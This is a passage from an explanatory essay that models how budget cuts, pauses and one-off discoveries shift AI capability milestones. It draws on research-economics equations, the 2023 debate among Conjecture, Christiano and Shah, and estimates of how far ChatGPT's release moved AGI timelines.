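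After a proportional budget cut, a lab with a growing budget reaches its planned capability with less delay than a lab with a flat budget, but it is just as far below plan on the original target date. For example, two labs under the exponential law might each expect to reach eight times their starting capability in three years, one on a flat budget and the other on a budget that triples every year. If both spend 10 percent less than planned throughout, both will be at 6.5 times their starting capability after three years, 19 percent lower than planned. The lab with the growing budget then reaches eight times in another 34 days, compared with four months for the other lab, because by then it spends more than three times as much per day.

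After a temporary cut, the time lag and the level gap behave even more differently. Once the lab restores its budget, the amount it failed to spend stays fixed. That shortfall keeps the lab a constant percentage below its original path under the exponential law, and a constant number of points below it under the linear law. But as the budget grows, the same sum represents fewer days of spending, so the time lag shrinks.

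*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* considers a similar case, in which a lab's compute doubles every six months. The lab takes 18 months to go from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. The paper assumes that halving research compute slows progress by only 29 percent. On that assumption, halving the share of compute for capability research would delay the second AI by 4.1 months, or 7.5 months if compute did not grow. If progress were strictly proportional to research compute, the delays would be 5.4 months with growing compute and 18 months with constant compute.

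### Pauses and the replay identity

A pause is a temporary cut of 100 percent, and its effect on progress depends on whether the budget keeps growing in the meantime. If a lab stops capability research for a year but its computing power keeps growing on schedule, it resumes with three times the budget it had when it stopped. If growth stops too, it resumes with the old budget and must follow the original spending plan from the beginning.

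| Milestone originally due after | Delay if the budget keeps growing during a one-year pause | Delay if budget growth stops too |
|---|---|---|
| a few days | about 12 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 8.4 months | 12 months |
| 1 year | 5.6 months | 12 months |
| 2 years | 2.2 months | 12 months |
| 3 years | 24 days | 12 months |

Even in the middle column, the next small step in capability comes a year late. The lab makes up time only on later steps, which it takes with a larger budget than it would have had without the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* therefore measures the delay at every milestone and uses the largest, since a rival could overtake the lab at any point. In its main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start makes the lab only 5.2 months late at the end of the 18-month period, but the paper still counts the pause as using 12 months of the lab's lead.

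The right-hand column illustrates what the paper calls the replay identity. The paper writes K(t) for a lab's total compute, which grows at a steady rate G, and x₀ for the share that the original plan gives to capability research. If the lab starts τ months late, it can shrink that share to x₀·e^(−Gτ). At any time u after the late start, its research compute is

x₀·e^(−Gτ)·K(τ + u) = x₀·K(u).

The growth of total compute during the delay cancels the reduction in the share, so the late lab has the same research compute at each stage as it would have had under the original plan. It also starts from the same capability, so it advances at the same pace and reaches every milestone exactly τ months late. In the paper's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a lab that waits a year can follow the same path with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

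The lab chooses this outcome, and could partly catch up by putting half its compute back into capability research. The paper recommends considering the slower path because it leaves seven-eighths of the compute free for safety research or customers. In one version, the lab puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then repeats the original path and gives safety research all the compute that capability research doesn't need, so customers get none for 30 months.

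The identity requires less than the fixed-price rule. Each milestone has a fixed price in total spending only if the pace is strictly proportional to the budget. For an exact replay, the pace can depend on the lab's current capability and resources in any way, as long as it doesn't also depend on the date. Total compute must also keep growing as planned during the delay, or the lab must restore its research resources to the original schedule in some other way.

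After a pause, a lab may not simply repeat its original path τ months late. If other labs publish useful methods during the pause, the lab resumes with better ideas and arrives less than τ months late. Safety research may also improve capability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests a version in which a fifth of safety compute acts like capability research, so a lab that moves its compute to safety keeps advancing during the pause. A lab that loses experienced researchers while it waits may instead progress more slowly afterwards than the original plan assumed.

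A pause of a few weeks would not stop hardware already on order from arriving. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, which estimates the company's outstanding chip contracts at about $800 billion. Suppose a lab on the tripling budget halted all capability research for six weeks, the length of the training delay Anthropic announced in November, while its compute kept growing. A milestone due a year after the start of the pause would be about two weeks late. This probably overstates the effect of such a delay, because a company can postpone one training run and continue other research.

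A longer pause is more likely to affect a lab's budget. Customers may leave for better models, investors may hesitate, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that a lab with no use for its freed compute would eventually build less. The delay could then approach the full length of the pause. A legal limit on buying chips would have that effect directly. A limit on a lab's spending would have a slightly weaker effect because chips keep getting cheaper.

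### Rivals and time to prepare

Level gaps matter when organisations compete on a given date. A customer comparing two products this week cares which one can do more, and people defending a computer network have to match the tools attackers have now. After five years with a flat budget cut by 10 percent, the doubling lab is 29 percent behind a rival that made no cut, while the linear lab that started at 100 is 4 percent behind. Whether such a cut would make a company uncompetitive depends on which law is right and on whether percentages on the capability scale correspond to anything customers would notice.

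Time lags matter when people need to prepare for a milestone. Under either equation, a 34-day delay gives governments 34 more days to bring a law into force, or a lab 34 more days to get its safety tests ready, before AI systems can do a certain kind of work. The resources taken from capability research may do more for preparation than the delay does. If Anthropic moved a tenth of its non-safety research compute to safety, safety would get about two and a half times as much compute as before.

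In a race to be first, the lag can also be compared with the length of the lead. A 34-day lag could use up much of a two-month lead over another American company, but a much smaller part of the lead that Amodei describes over Chinese models.

A lead in months isn't necessarily the time a rival needs to catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) distinguishes the capability gap between two countries from two measures of time. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the catch-up time is how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead. In his main scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch a leader that halts, because most of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Both figures are judgments he takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting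 group, and he doesn't present them as measurements.

Gan then supposes that both countries agree to pause research while their compute keeps growing. The capability gap stays fixed. If the follower secretly resumed research at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it resumed after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, because it would have more compute. Inspectors who looked only at the capability gap would miss that the leader's time to respond had fallen by about half over those two years.

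The catch-up time is shorter still if the follower has as much compute as the leader. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind would then need 4.4 months without copying. It needs less than six months because, although it has to put in the same total research effort as the leader did over the previous six months, it starts with the larger compute budget that both countries have reached since then.

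## What a one-off advance does to later dates

A lasting budget change alters the pace of progress. A discovery can instead raise a lab's capability by an amount ΔC almost at once, after which the lab keeps the same budget and its progress follows the same equation.

### The time a jump saves

Under the linear law, a lab at capability C needs (M − C)/k years to reach a milestone M. After the jump it needs (M − C − ΔC)/k, so the discovery saves

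ΔC/k

years. Under the exponential law, the wait falls from ln(M/C)/k to ln(M/(C + ΔC))/k. Subtracting the second from the first cancels M and leaves a saving of

ln(1 + ΔC/C)/k.

Each formula gives the time the lab would have needed to make the same gain through ordinary research. Because the formulas don't contain M, every milestone beyond the jump arrives early by the same amount. Milestones within the jump arrive early by less, since a level the lab was going to reach next week can't arrive more than a week early.

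For the lab that starts at 100 and improves by 20 points a year, a discovery worth 20 points saves a year under the linear law. Under the exponential law, it saves 10.9 months, because the lab would have sped up slightly while gaining those 20 points without the discovery. The table shows the exponential case.

| Years after the discovery | Capability without it | Capability with it | Lead in points | Lead in time |
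|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 20 | 10.9 months |
| 5 | 272 | 326 | 54 | 10.9 months |
| 10 | 739 | 887 | 148 | 10.9 months |

The lead in points grows more than sevenfold in ten years, while the lead in time stays the same.

Both formulas assume that k is constant. If the budget is growing, the lead in time shrinks, just as the lag from a temporary cut does. Suppose that on the first day, the lab whose budget triples yearly makes a discovery worth its whole first year of research, or $182 million. The milestone due after one year arrives a year early, but the one due after three years arrives only about 26 days early, because by then the lab spends $182 million in less than a month.

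### The argument over compounding

In February 2023, some AI safety researchers argued about whether a small early advance brings later dates forward by a large amount. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, started the argument. It criticised researchers who justify work that makes AI more capable by saying that others would soon do it anyway. Its main example was a defence that Paul Christiano had published three weeks earlier in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano had worked on at OpenAI, uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers they rate highly.

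Conjecture answered that small steps taken slightly early can have large effects later. Its graph showed two exponential curves of capability, one starting slightly above the other. A red line marked the first "lethal" artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. The higher curve reached that line much sooner.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that the increase in the graph wasn't small. By his reading, it equalled a third to a half of the progress remaining before the catastrophe, measured in time. To cause it, a single group would need something like a training method that produced GPT-3's abilities with GPT-2's compute. He asked Conjecture to write down its equations and put numbers in them.

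Another commenter read the graph similarly. The upper curve was about twice as high as the lower one when it reached AGI, so if both had the same doubling time, the "small" increase was a full doubling of capability at once. If a jump brings AGI in 10 years instead of 15, it must equal five years of progress. The commenter thought it more realistic to slide the curve sideways, so that a small shift early on stays the same size later.

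Conjecture replied that it had quickly copied the graph from a whiteboard drawing and meant no mathematical claim beyond the existence of compounding. It said people underestimate small actions because they can't see the later effects. Its example was a discovery worth $2 billion of extra investment today, compounding at 20 percent a year. After ten years that investment would have grown to about $12.4 billion, whereas the same discovery made in year ten would add only $2 billion.

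Shah replied that if growth is exponential (dC/dt = kC), thinking about compounding adds nothing to an estimate of timing. An advance brings AGI forward, he wrote, by however long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same advance now. Under exponential growth, a field that jumps a year ahead reaches every later milestone a year early. He also questioned the switch to measuring progress in dollars, and asked why a discovery should be worth the same sum now and in ten years.

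A third participant, who worked at OpenAI, distinguished two claims that were conflated in the graph. Early gains do compound into larger differences in capability, but not into a larger change in the date, at least under the exponential law. Shah agreed, and thought only the claim about the date mattered for the dispute.

Shah was right on this point. Conjecture had treated lethal AGI as a deadline for safety research, and a one-off advance makes that deadline earlier by a fixed amount, the time it saved.

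### Whether an early advance is worth more

Conjecture's argument is stronger if a discovery adds a fixed number of points instead of a fixed percentage. The table compares the two kinds of discovery under the exponential law, with the time saved measured in doubling times.

| Capability when the advance comes | Time saved by adding 1 point | Time saved by doubling capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
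| 2 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 1 |

Under the exponential law, an extra point at a capability of 1 is a full doubling, so it saves one doubling time. At a capability of 8, it is a gain of one eighth, which the field would have made in about a sixth of a doubling time. The same advance therefore saves about six times as much time at 1 as at 8. Under the linear law, an extra point always saves the same amount of time, and a doubling saves more the later it comes.

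Many AI discoveries act more like percentage improvements. A method that lets a lab train an equally good model with half the compute doubles effective compute whether the lab has a thousand chips or a million. If effective compute is the measure of capability, then under the exponential law the method saves one doubling time whenever it is discovered. Some methods help more at later dates because their advantage grows with the size of the training run, as the Transformer's did in one comparison.

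Other discoveries save no time until models are good enough for them to work. Christiano expected some of the follow-up methods to RLHF to start working on fairly small language models, but they needed about 100 times the scale he expected.

The two sides also disagreed about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. Conjecture argued that the idea stayed within a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-based game, for a few years, and that this delay drastically slowed progress. Christiano replied in the comments that the technique became popular at about the time models became able to use it well, so the delay had almost no effect on later dates. Neither side offered a measurement of the delay's effect.

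Under the resource-proportional assumption, money behaves differently from the savings account in Conjecture's example because each milestone costs a fixed total. An extra $2 billion leaves $2 billion less to spend before the milestone. If the field is spending $20 billion a year by then, the milestone comes about five weeks early. At $200 billion a year, it comes less than four days early. The effect is the same whether the extra money arrived ten years before the milestone or one. An early investment can do more only if it attracts further investment or makes later research more productive than the equation already assumes.

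The OpenAI participant wondered whether the date might shift by more under a hyperbolic law, in which the pace rises faster than capability itself. Suppose dC/dt = kC², the case r = 2 in Ord's family of equations. A jump from C to C + ΔC then saves

(1/C − 1/(C + ΔC))/k

years. The milestone is absent here too, so the time saved still doesn't grow after the jump. What changes is the value of an early percentage gain. Going from 100 to 200 takes twice as long as going from 200 to 400, so a discovery that doubles capability saves twice as much time at 100 as at 200.

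Conjecture also said that progress often follows an S-curve, flattening once researchers have exhausted the current approach. On such a curve, a late advance saves more time than an early one of the same percentage. For example, if capability C follows dC/dt = kC(1 − C/H), with a ceiling H of 1,000 and k = 0.2 per year, a 20 percent jump at 100 saves about one year. The same jump at 500 saves about two, because ordinary progress has slowed by then.

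### If someone else would have found it anyway

The calculations so far assume that the discovery adds to the progress the field would have made without it. Suppose instead that another team would have made the same discovery a year later. Under the exponential law, multiplying capability by 1.2 now and then growing for a year gives the same result as growing for a year and then multiplying by 1.2. The field is therefore 20 percent ahead for that year and exactly where it would have been afterwards. Under the linear law, a gain of a fixed number of points also leaves no lasting lead.

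In other cases, a small lead can last. If the discovery adds 20 points under the exponential law, making it a year early gives the lab in the example 146.6 points at the end of the year instead of 142.1, putting it slightly less than two months ahead. The second team can also work on something else, so the field may keep part of the year it saved.

This supports the argument Conjecture criticized, but only for discoveries that really were about to happen. Conjecture warned that few researchers work at the cutting edge and that an idea obvious to one of them may not be obvious to others. In Christiano's view, the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner, so work that others would repeat still has an effect, and its harm has to be estimated and compared with its benefits.

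In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

Christiano also thought that any lead would shrink over time. In the discussion of Conjecture's post, he suggested that making AI look a year more advanced now might bring the final date forward by only half a year, because other processes, such as building more computing power and training new researchers, also take time and would not be a year further along. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies technological trends, reported some contrary evidence from preliminary, unpublished work on AI and other technologies. In that work, a large advance seemed to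 have no effect on the later percentage rate of progress. If so, the field would keep its full lead, as the exponential law implies.

### How far ChatGPT's release moved the date

Comments on Christiano's post from the same period included two estimates of how much sooner AGI would arrive because OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He treated this as equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research.

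Christiano found the figure unreasonable at first. He argued that ChatGPT had impressed people because they underestimated what language models could already do, and that they would have found out by GPT-4's release at the latest. He thought it better to ask how many dollars of investment had come sooner, and how much sooner.

Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing once Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment, including spending inside large technology companies. He put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment by that much. He guessed that such a rise would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for everything else, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four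 weeks.

Strict proportionality gives a similar answer. If investment stayed flat, an extra 2 to 5 percent of one year's spending would save 7 to 18 days. If annual investment had doubled by the time AGI arrived, the same money would save 4 to 9 days. Christiano said his figure also depended on diminishing returns, on the importance of skilled people and on how much of the growth in investment would have happened anyway.

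Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected a large share of the new money to go directly into building AGI, and guessed that each dollar would speed up its arrival three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment. In the equation k = aR, he gave this money a higher a. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified competition between companies, which raised his average further.

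| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | 2 to 5 percent, accepted for the sake of the estimate | about $10 billion |
| Effect of each extra dollar | about average | 3 to 5 times the average |
| Competition between companies | some further acceleration | a small chance of a very large effect |
| AGI arrives earlier by | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

Both men made these judgements in early 2023, and neither could observe what would have happened without the release. Christiano said he hadn't thought about his figure much, and Habryka said he was hugely uncertain about the value of a dollar. Elsewhere in the discussion, Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after Reuters reported that it had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

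Total AI investment was also uncertain. Another commenter thought Habryka's figures were inflated and guessed that the major companies would together invest about $50 billion in 2023. If that had been the whole field's spending, $10 billion would have been a fifth of a year's investment, or about ten weeks' worth at a flat budget, even without Habryka's multiplier.

Christiano and Habryka both thought the change in date might not be the most important effect. Christiano suspected that the number of people entering the field mattered more. Habryka was most worried about the number of competing companies, because he expected Google and Microsoft to be less careful than the existing AGI labs and thought their involvement would make regulation harder.

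## Diminishing returns to resources and harder ideas

The calculations so far have assumed that a lab with half the budget progresses half as fast. Economists who study research usually expect it to lose less than that. They also expect each further advance to take more work than the last. Charles Jones combined the two ideas in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). With capability in place of the economy's stock of knowledge, his equation is

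dC/dt = aR^ε·C^(1−β).

The exponent ε, the resource elasticity, sets how strongly the pace of progress responds to resources. The difficulty parameter β sets how quickly progress gets harder as capability rises. When ε and β are both 1, the last factor is C⁰ = 1 and the equation becomes the linear law, dC/dt = aR. When ε is 1 and β is 0, it becomes the exponential law, dC/dt = aRC. Ord's exponent r is 1 − β, so his intermediate law has β = ½.

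Jones was trying to explain why productivity was growing no faster even though the number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen about fivefold since 1950. Earlier theories had in effect set β to 0, which means that more researchers should produce a higher percentage growth rate. If β is above 0, a growing research effort can produce steady growth instead of accelerating growth.

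### Why twice the resources may not double the pace

Duplicated work is one reason for an ε below 1. Two teams that can't see each other's results may test the same idea, so doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the number of distinct findings. Larger organisations also spend more of their time on coordination.

Some research has to happen in sequence. Suppose an experiment takes a month and its result determines what to try next. A lab with ten times the compute can run ten experiments this month, but ten successive experiments still take ten months. A lab that loses a little compute can also drop its least promising experiments first.

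Multiplying resources by some factor multiplies the pace by that factor raised to the power ε. The table gives the immediate effect at a given level of capability.

| Change in resources | ε = 1 | ε = ½ | ε = ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 100 percent faster | 41 percent faster | 19 percent faster |
| Cut by 10 percent | 10 percent slower | 5 percent slower | 3 percent slower |
| Cut by 50 percent | 50 percent slower | 29 percent slower | 16 percent slower |
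| Cut by 90 percent | 10 times slower | 3.2 times slower | 1.8 times slower |

Cutting only one resource slows progress less than cutting both by the same proportion. Whitfill and colleagues use Jones's equation for progress in algorithms. In one version, they combine experiment compute E and researchers L into a single input, E^(1−w)·L^w, where w is the weight on researchers. If w and ε are both one half, the elasticity of progress with respect to compute alone is one quarter. If a lab cut its experiment compute by 10 percent and kept all its researchers, its algorithms would improve about 3 percent more slowly.

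A constant ε also means that cutting compute from 100 units to 90 slows progress by the same percentage as cutting it from 10 to 9. A constant ε is harder to believe for very large cuts, because some experiments need a minimum number of chips, and a lab with fewer can't learn the same thing from a smaller version.

With diminishing returns, each milestone requires a fixed amount of accumulated R^ε rather than a fixed amount of total spending, so a lab that wants to reach it sooner has to spend more. Suppose ε is one half and two labs each spend $1 billion, one in a single year and the other at $100 million a year for ten years. With R in millions of dollars per year, the fast spender accumulates √1000, or about 32 units of research, and the slow spender accumulates 10 × √100 = 100. The slow spender gets about three times as much research for the same money but takes ten times as long.

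### Models that set ε to one half

Four November 2026 papers by the economist Li Gan on slowing AI development use ε = ½. The only resource in these papers is research compute, so quadrupling it doubles the pace. If a lab's compute doubles every six months, its research capacity doubles every twelve months.

None of the passages that introduce the value of one half gives a measurement of it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* lists it among "illustrative parameters". *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and Gan's paper on agreements between countries label it as assumed and note that they don't estimate such parameters. Because the four papers share an author and a model, their agreement isn't independent evidence for the value.

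The choice of ε affects the conclusions. In the paper on agreements, the follower country's own research produces as much as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would. With square-root returns, that gives the follower about 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability. If ε were 1, it would need 13 percent of the leader's compute to reach that pace.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* uses other values of ε to examine whether a lab should take extra safety compute from its customers or from capability research. Taking one percentage point of the lab's compute from capability research delays the final milestone by 0.11 months when ε is 0.5 and by 0.08 months when ε is 0.3. In the main scenario, if ε is below 0.31, the delay matters so little that the compute should always come from research. If ε is above 0.85, it should come from customers, even if they could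 never use the compute that research frees once it has finished.

Gan also assumes diminishing returns to safety research. In his main scenario, a lab starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research and 5 percent in safety. Initially, half of its safety progress requires no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. If the lab moves a tenth of its capability compute to safety, doubling the safety share to 10 percent, capability research slows by 5 percent and safety research speeds up by about 21 percent. Even if the lab put all its compute into safety, safety research would go only 2.7 times as fast as it did at the start.

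### Why progress gets harder

Researchers tend to try the cheapest and most promising ideas first, so later gains come from ideas that are harder to think of or more expensive to test. Past discoveries also help, because they give researchers methods and tools to build on. The exponent 1 − β combines the two effects. If β is between 0 and 1, the number of points gained per year rises with capability, but less than proportionally. If β is above 1, it falls as capability rises. If β is negative, each advance makes the next percentage gain easier, which could happen if AI systems do more and more of the research.

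To solve the equation for β above 0, divide both sides by C^(1−β) and add up over time, as before. The result is

C^β = C₀^β + βa·Q,

where Q is the accumulated total of R^ε since the start. If a lab freezes its resources, Q rises by the same amount each year, so C^β rises in a straight line. In the long run, C then grows in proportion to t^(1/β). For β = ½, the square root of capability rises steadily and capability grows with the square of time.

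The table follows a lab that freezes its resources when its capability is 100 and growing at 50 points a year.

| β | Capability after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Growth rate in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential law) | 165 | 1,218 | 14,841 | 50 percent a year |
| 0.2 | 161 | 759 | 3,200 | 25 percent a year |
| ½ | 156 | 506 | 1,225 | 14 percent a year |
| 1 (linear law) | 150 | 350 | 600 | 8 percent a year |
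| 2 | 141 | 245 | 332 | 5 percent a year |

After a year, the five cases are hard to tell apart, but after ten years the highest is about 45 times the lowest. With fixed resources, each doubling of capability takes 2^β times as long as the one before. That is 15 percent longer if β is 0.2, 41 percent longer if β is 0.5, and twice as long under the linear law, where β is 1.

Unlike ε, β depends on the scale used for capability. Squaring every capability score halves β but keeps the form of the equation the same. A β estimated for one measure, such as training efficiency, therefore doesn't automatically apply to another, such as the time horizon.

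### When resources keep growing

The percentage growth rate of capability, G, is the pace divided by C:

G = aR^ε/C^β.

Suppose resources grow at a constant rate g. The top of the fraction then grows at εg and the bottom grows at βG. If G is below εg/β, the top grows faster and G rises. If G is above εg/β, the bottom grows faster and G falls. Capability therefore settles into growth at

G = εg/β.

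In this steady state, growing resources exactly offset the growing difficulty. If a lab triples its resources every year and ε equals β, its capability also triples every year. Even the linear law gives exponential growth in capability when resources grow exponentially. If ε = ½ and β = 1, tripling resources every year raises capability by 73 percent annually.

Growth-rate proportionality follows from the same formula, since halving g halves G. Whitfill and colleagues apply it to algorithms to get their rule for the time horizon. This proportionality is compatible with a pace that depends on current resources. Just after a cut in resources, the pace is multiplied by (1 − s)^ε, where s is the share cut. If resources then resume their old growth, the growth rate of capability gradually returns to εg/β.

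Once capability is near its steady path, the gap between its growth rate and the steady-state rate halves about every ln 2/(εg) years. For a lab that triples its resources every year, halving takes 7.6 months if ε is 1 and 15 months if ε is one half. If resource growth falls to 20 percent a year, halving takes 7.6 years at ε = ½. A lab that slowed its spending growth that sharply would continue for years to progress faster than the steady-state formula predicts.

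If resources are cut once by a share s and then keep growing at rate g, the delay approaches −ln(1 − s)/g, as it does under strict proportionality. Neither ε nor β changes this limit, because the reduced resources still follow the original plan at a fixed lag. A lower ε makes the immediate slowdown smaller, but it also makes later resource growth less effective at helping the lab catch up.

The table shows the effect of a 90 percent cut on a milestone originally due in three years. The delays hold for any β.

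| ε | Immediate pace | Delay with flat resources | Delay with resources tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times slower | 27 years | 25 months |
| ½ | 3.2 times slower | 6.5 years | 22 months |
| ¼ | 1.8 times slower | 2.3 years | 16 months |

The delay is almost twelve times as long at ε = 1 as at ε = ¼ if resources stay flat, but only about one and a half times as long if they triple every year. With yearly tripling, all three delays approach 25 months for more distant milestones, so a lab that expects its compute to keep growing can estimate the eventual delay without knowing ε well.

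*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes an extreme case. If three labs agreed on the research share that maximised their joint profits, allowing for the risk of catastrophe, each would cut capability research from 50 percent of its compute to 0.06 percent, and development would take 69 months instead of 18. The 69-month figure assumes square-root returns, and nobody has evidence that these hold for a cut of more than 800-fold. But with ε = 1, the same formula gives about 75 months, only six months longer. In both cases, most of the delay is the time that compute, doubling every six months, needs to make up for the cut.

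The gap in capability is more sensitive to ε and β than the delay is. In the long run, a one-time cut of a fraction s leaves capability at (1 − s)^(ε/β) of what it would have been. A 10 percent cut leaves capability 10 percent lower at a lab where ε equals β, and 41 percent lower at a lab where ε is 1 and β is 0.2. The delay is the same for both labs, but it leaves a larger gap at the second because capability grows faster there.

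### Computer chips

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They define research productivity as the percentage growth of an outcome divided by the number of researchers working to improve it. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers.

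For computer chips, the outcome is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or growth of about 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers and found that research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8 percent a year. Because chip density grew at a roughly constant rate, research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year.

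In the steady state, ε/β equals the growth rate of capability divided by the growth rate of resources. Here that is 35/6.8, or about 5. If ε is 1, as Bloom and colleagues assume in their main calculations, β is about 0.2. Each doubling of chip density needed about 15 percent more researchers than the one before.

Other pairs of values fit the same history equally well, including ε = ½ and β = 0.1. The table shows the consequences under Jones's equation, assuming the industry was in its steady state throughout.

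| | ε = 1, β = 0.2 | ε = ½, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of chip density, 1971–2014 | 22 | 22 |
| Immediate effect of a 10 percent cut | 10 percent slower | 5 percent slower |
| Eventual delay from that cut | 19 months | 19 months |
| Doublings by 2014 if effort had stayed at its 1971 level | 10 | 13 |

Data from steady growth is enough to estimate only the ratio ε/β. Estimating ε and β separately requires measuring progress while resources change at a different rate. AI data has the same limitation as long as compute and capability both rise steadily.

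Diminishing returns are milder for chips than for the wider economy. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. With ε = 1, they put β for the economy as a whole at 3.1, so each doubling of productivity takes between eight and nine times as much research effort as the last. The two values of β describe different scales, and they don't show which is closer to AI.

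### Objections to measuring ideas this way

The decline in research productivity depends on counting progress in percentages. The number of transistors on a chip rose more than a million-fold over the period. If progress is instead counted as transistors added per year, each researcher in 2014 achieved over 100,000 times as much as one in 1971. Using percentages is the analyst's choice, and a reasonable one for chips because buyers have kept finding uses for each doubling.

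Transistor density also leaves out much of what chip researchers do. Companies have improved energy use and reliability and designed new kinds of chip for graphics and phones. If a growing share of spending went to those aims, the effort behind density rose less than 18-fold. But Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity when they used the chip industry's overall productivity as the outcome, so the shift in spending is less likely to explain the whole decline.

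Economy-wide figures can also make ideas seem harder to find when they are not. If researchers spread out over more products, total effort can rise without making any single product improve faster. Bloom and colleagues studied chips, crops and medicines separately for that reason.

Chip companies treated Moore's law as a schedule and spent what they thought they needed to meet it. The spending figures therefore show how much effort accompanied steady progress, but not how much progress would have slowed with less spending. Some of the extra effort may also have gone into duplicated work at competing firms, in which case a low ε, rather than a high β, would explain part of the decline.

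Economists have estimated ε more directly by comparing companies' research spending with the number of patents they obtain. Kortum's *Equilibrium R&D and the Patent–R&D Ratio* (1993) cites estimates between 0.1 and 0.6. One half is therefore a defensible assumption, though towards the high end. Part of the range is below 0.31, where Gan's advice is always to take safety compute from capability research, and part is above it.

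Patents are a poor measure of ideas, since one may cover a minor change and another a new industry, and companies keep many discoveries secret. Griliches's survey *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (1990) reports that the elasticity of patents with respect to research spending is close to 1 when economists compare different companies and lower when they follow the same company over time. Following one company comes closer to measuring the effect of a budget cut. But a company may take years to turn extra spending into patents, and errors in the spending data push such estimates towards zero.

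The elasticity for one company can also differ from the elasticity for its whole field. An AI lab that cuts its research can still read its rivals' papers and copy their methods, which reduces the effect of the cut. If every lab cuts at once, there is less to copy, but the labs also waste less effort duplicating each other's discoveries.

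## What the record of spending and progress shows

Suppose METR's time horizon, C, grows exponentially at a rate proportional to resources, R, so that dC/dt = aRC, where a is a constant. The doubling time is then inversely proportional to resources. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. A thousandfold rise in resources should have cut the doubling time to about five hours.

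Resources did rise on that scale. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Training costs rose more slowly, by 3.5-fold a year, partly because chips improved. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's total compute grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The table shows how each increase should have changed the doubling time.

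| Resource | Growth | Earlier doubling time | Predicted doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training frontier models, since 2020 | 10,000-fold | 7 months | 31 minutes |
| Cost of training frontier models, over five years | 525-fold | 7 months | 10 hours |
| OpenAI's total compute, end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 17-fold | 6 months | 11 days |

The actual doubling time since 2024 has been between three and four months.

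The exponential law with a constant a is therefore wrong for the time horizon. But the test compares labs in 2020 with labs in 2026, which have much stronger systems as well as more resources, and the next doubling may be much harder to achieve. In Jones's equation, capability grows at the rate aR^ε/C^β. This rate stays the same if ε is 1 and C^β rises as fast as R, or if ε and β are both 0. A steady trend fits both cases, but halving the budget today would halve the pace in the first and change nothing in the second.

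The linear law does much better on this test if C is the time horizon in minutes. Under dC/dt = aR, if resources grow exponentially, capability eventually grows at the same percentage rate. Whitfill and colleagues observe that OpenAI's research compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. The record is thus compatible with progress being proportional to resources when progress is measured in minutes gained per year, but not when it is measured as a percentage gain per year.

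### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues use those two trends to forecast what would happen if compute grew more slowly. Let h be the time horizon, X training compute, E experiment compute and A the efficiency of algorithms, so that AX is effective compute. Their model has two equations:

h = F(AX)

dA/dt = aE^ε·A^(1−β).

F can be any smooth function. If a 1 percent rise in effective compute raises the horizon by γ percent, then

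growth rate of h = γ × (growth rate of X + growth rate of A).

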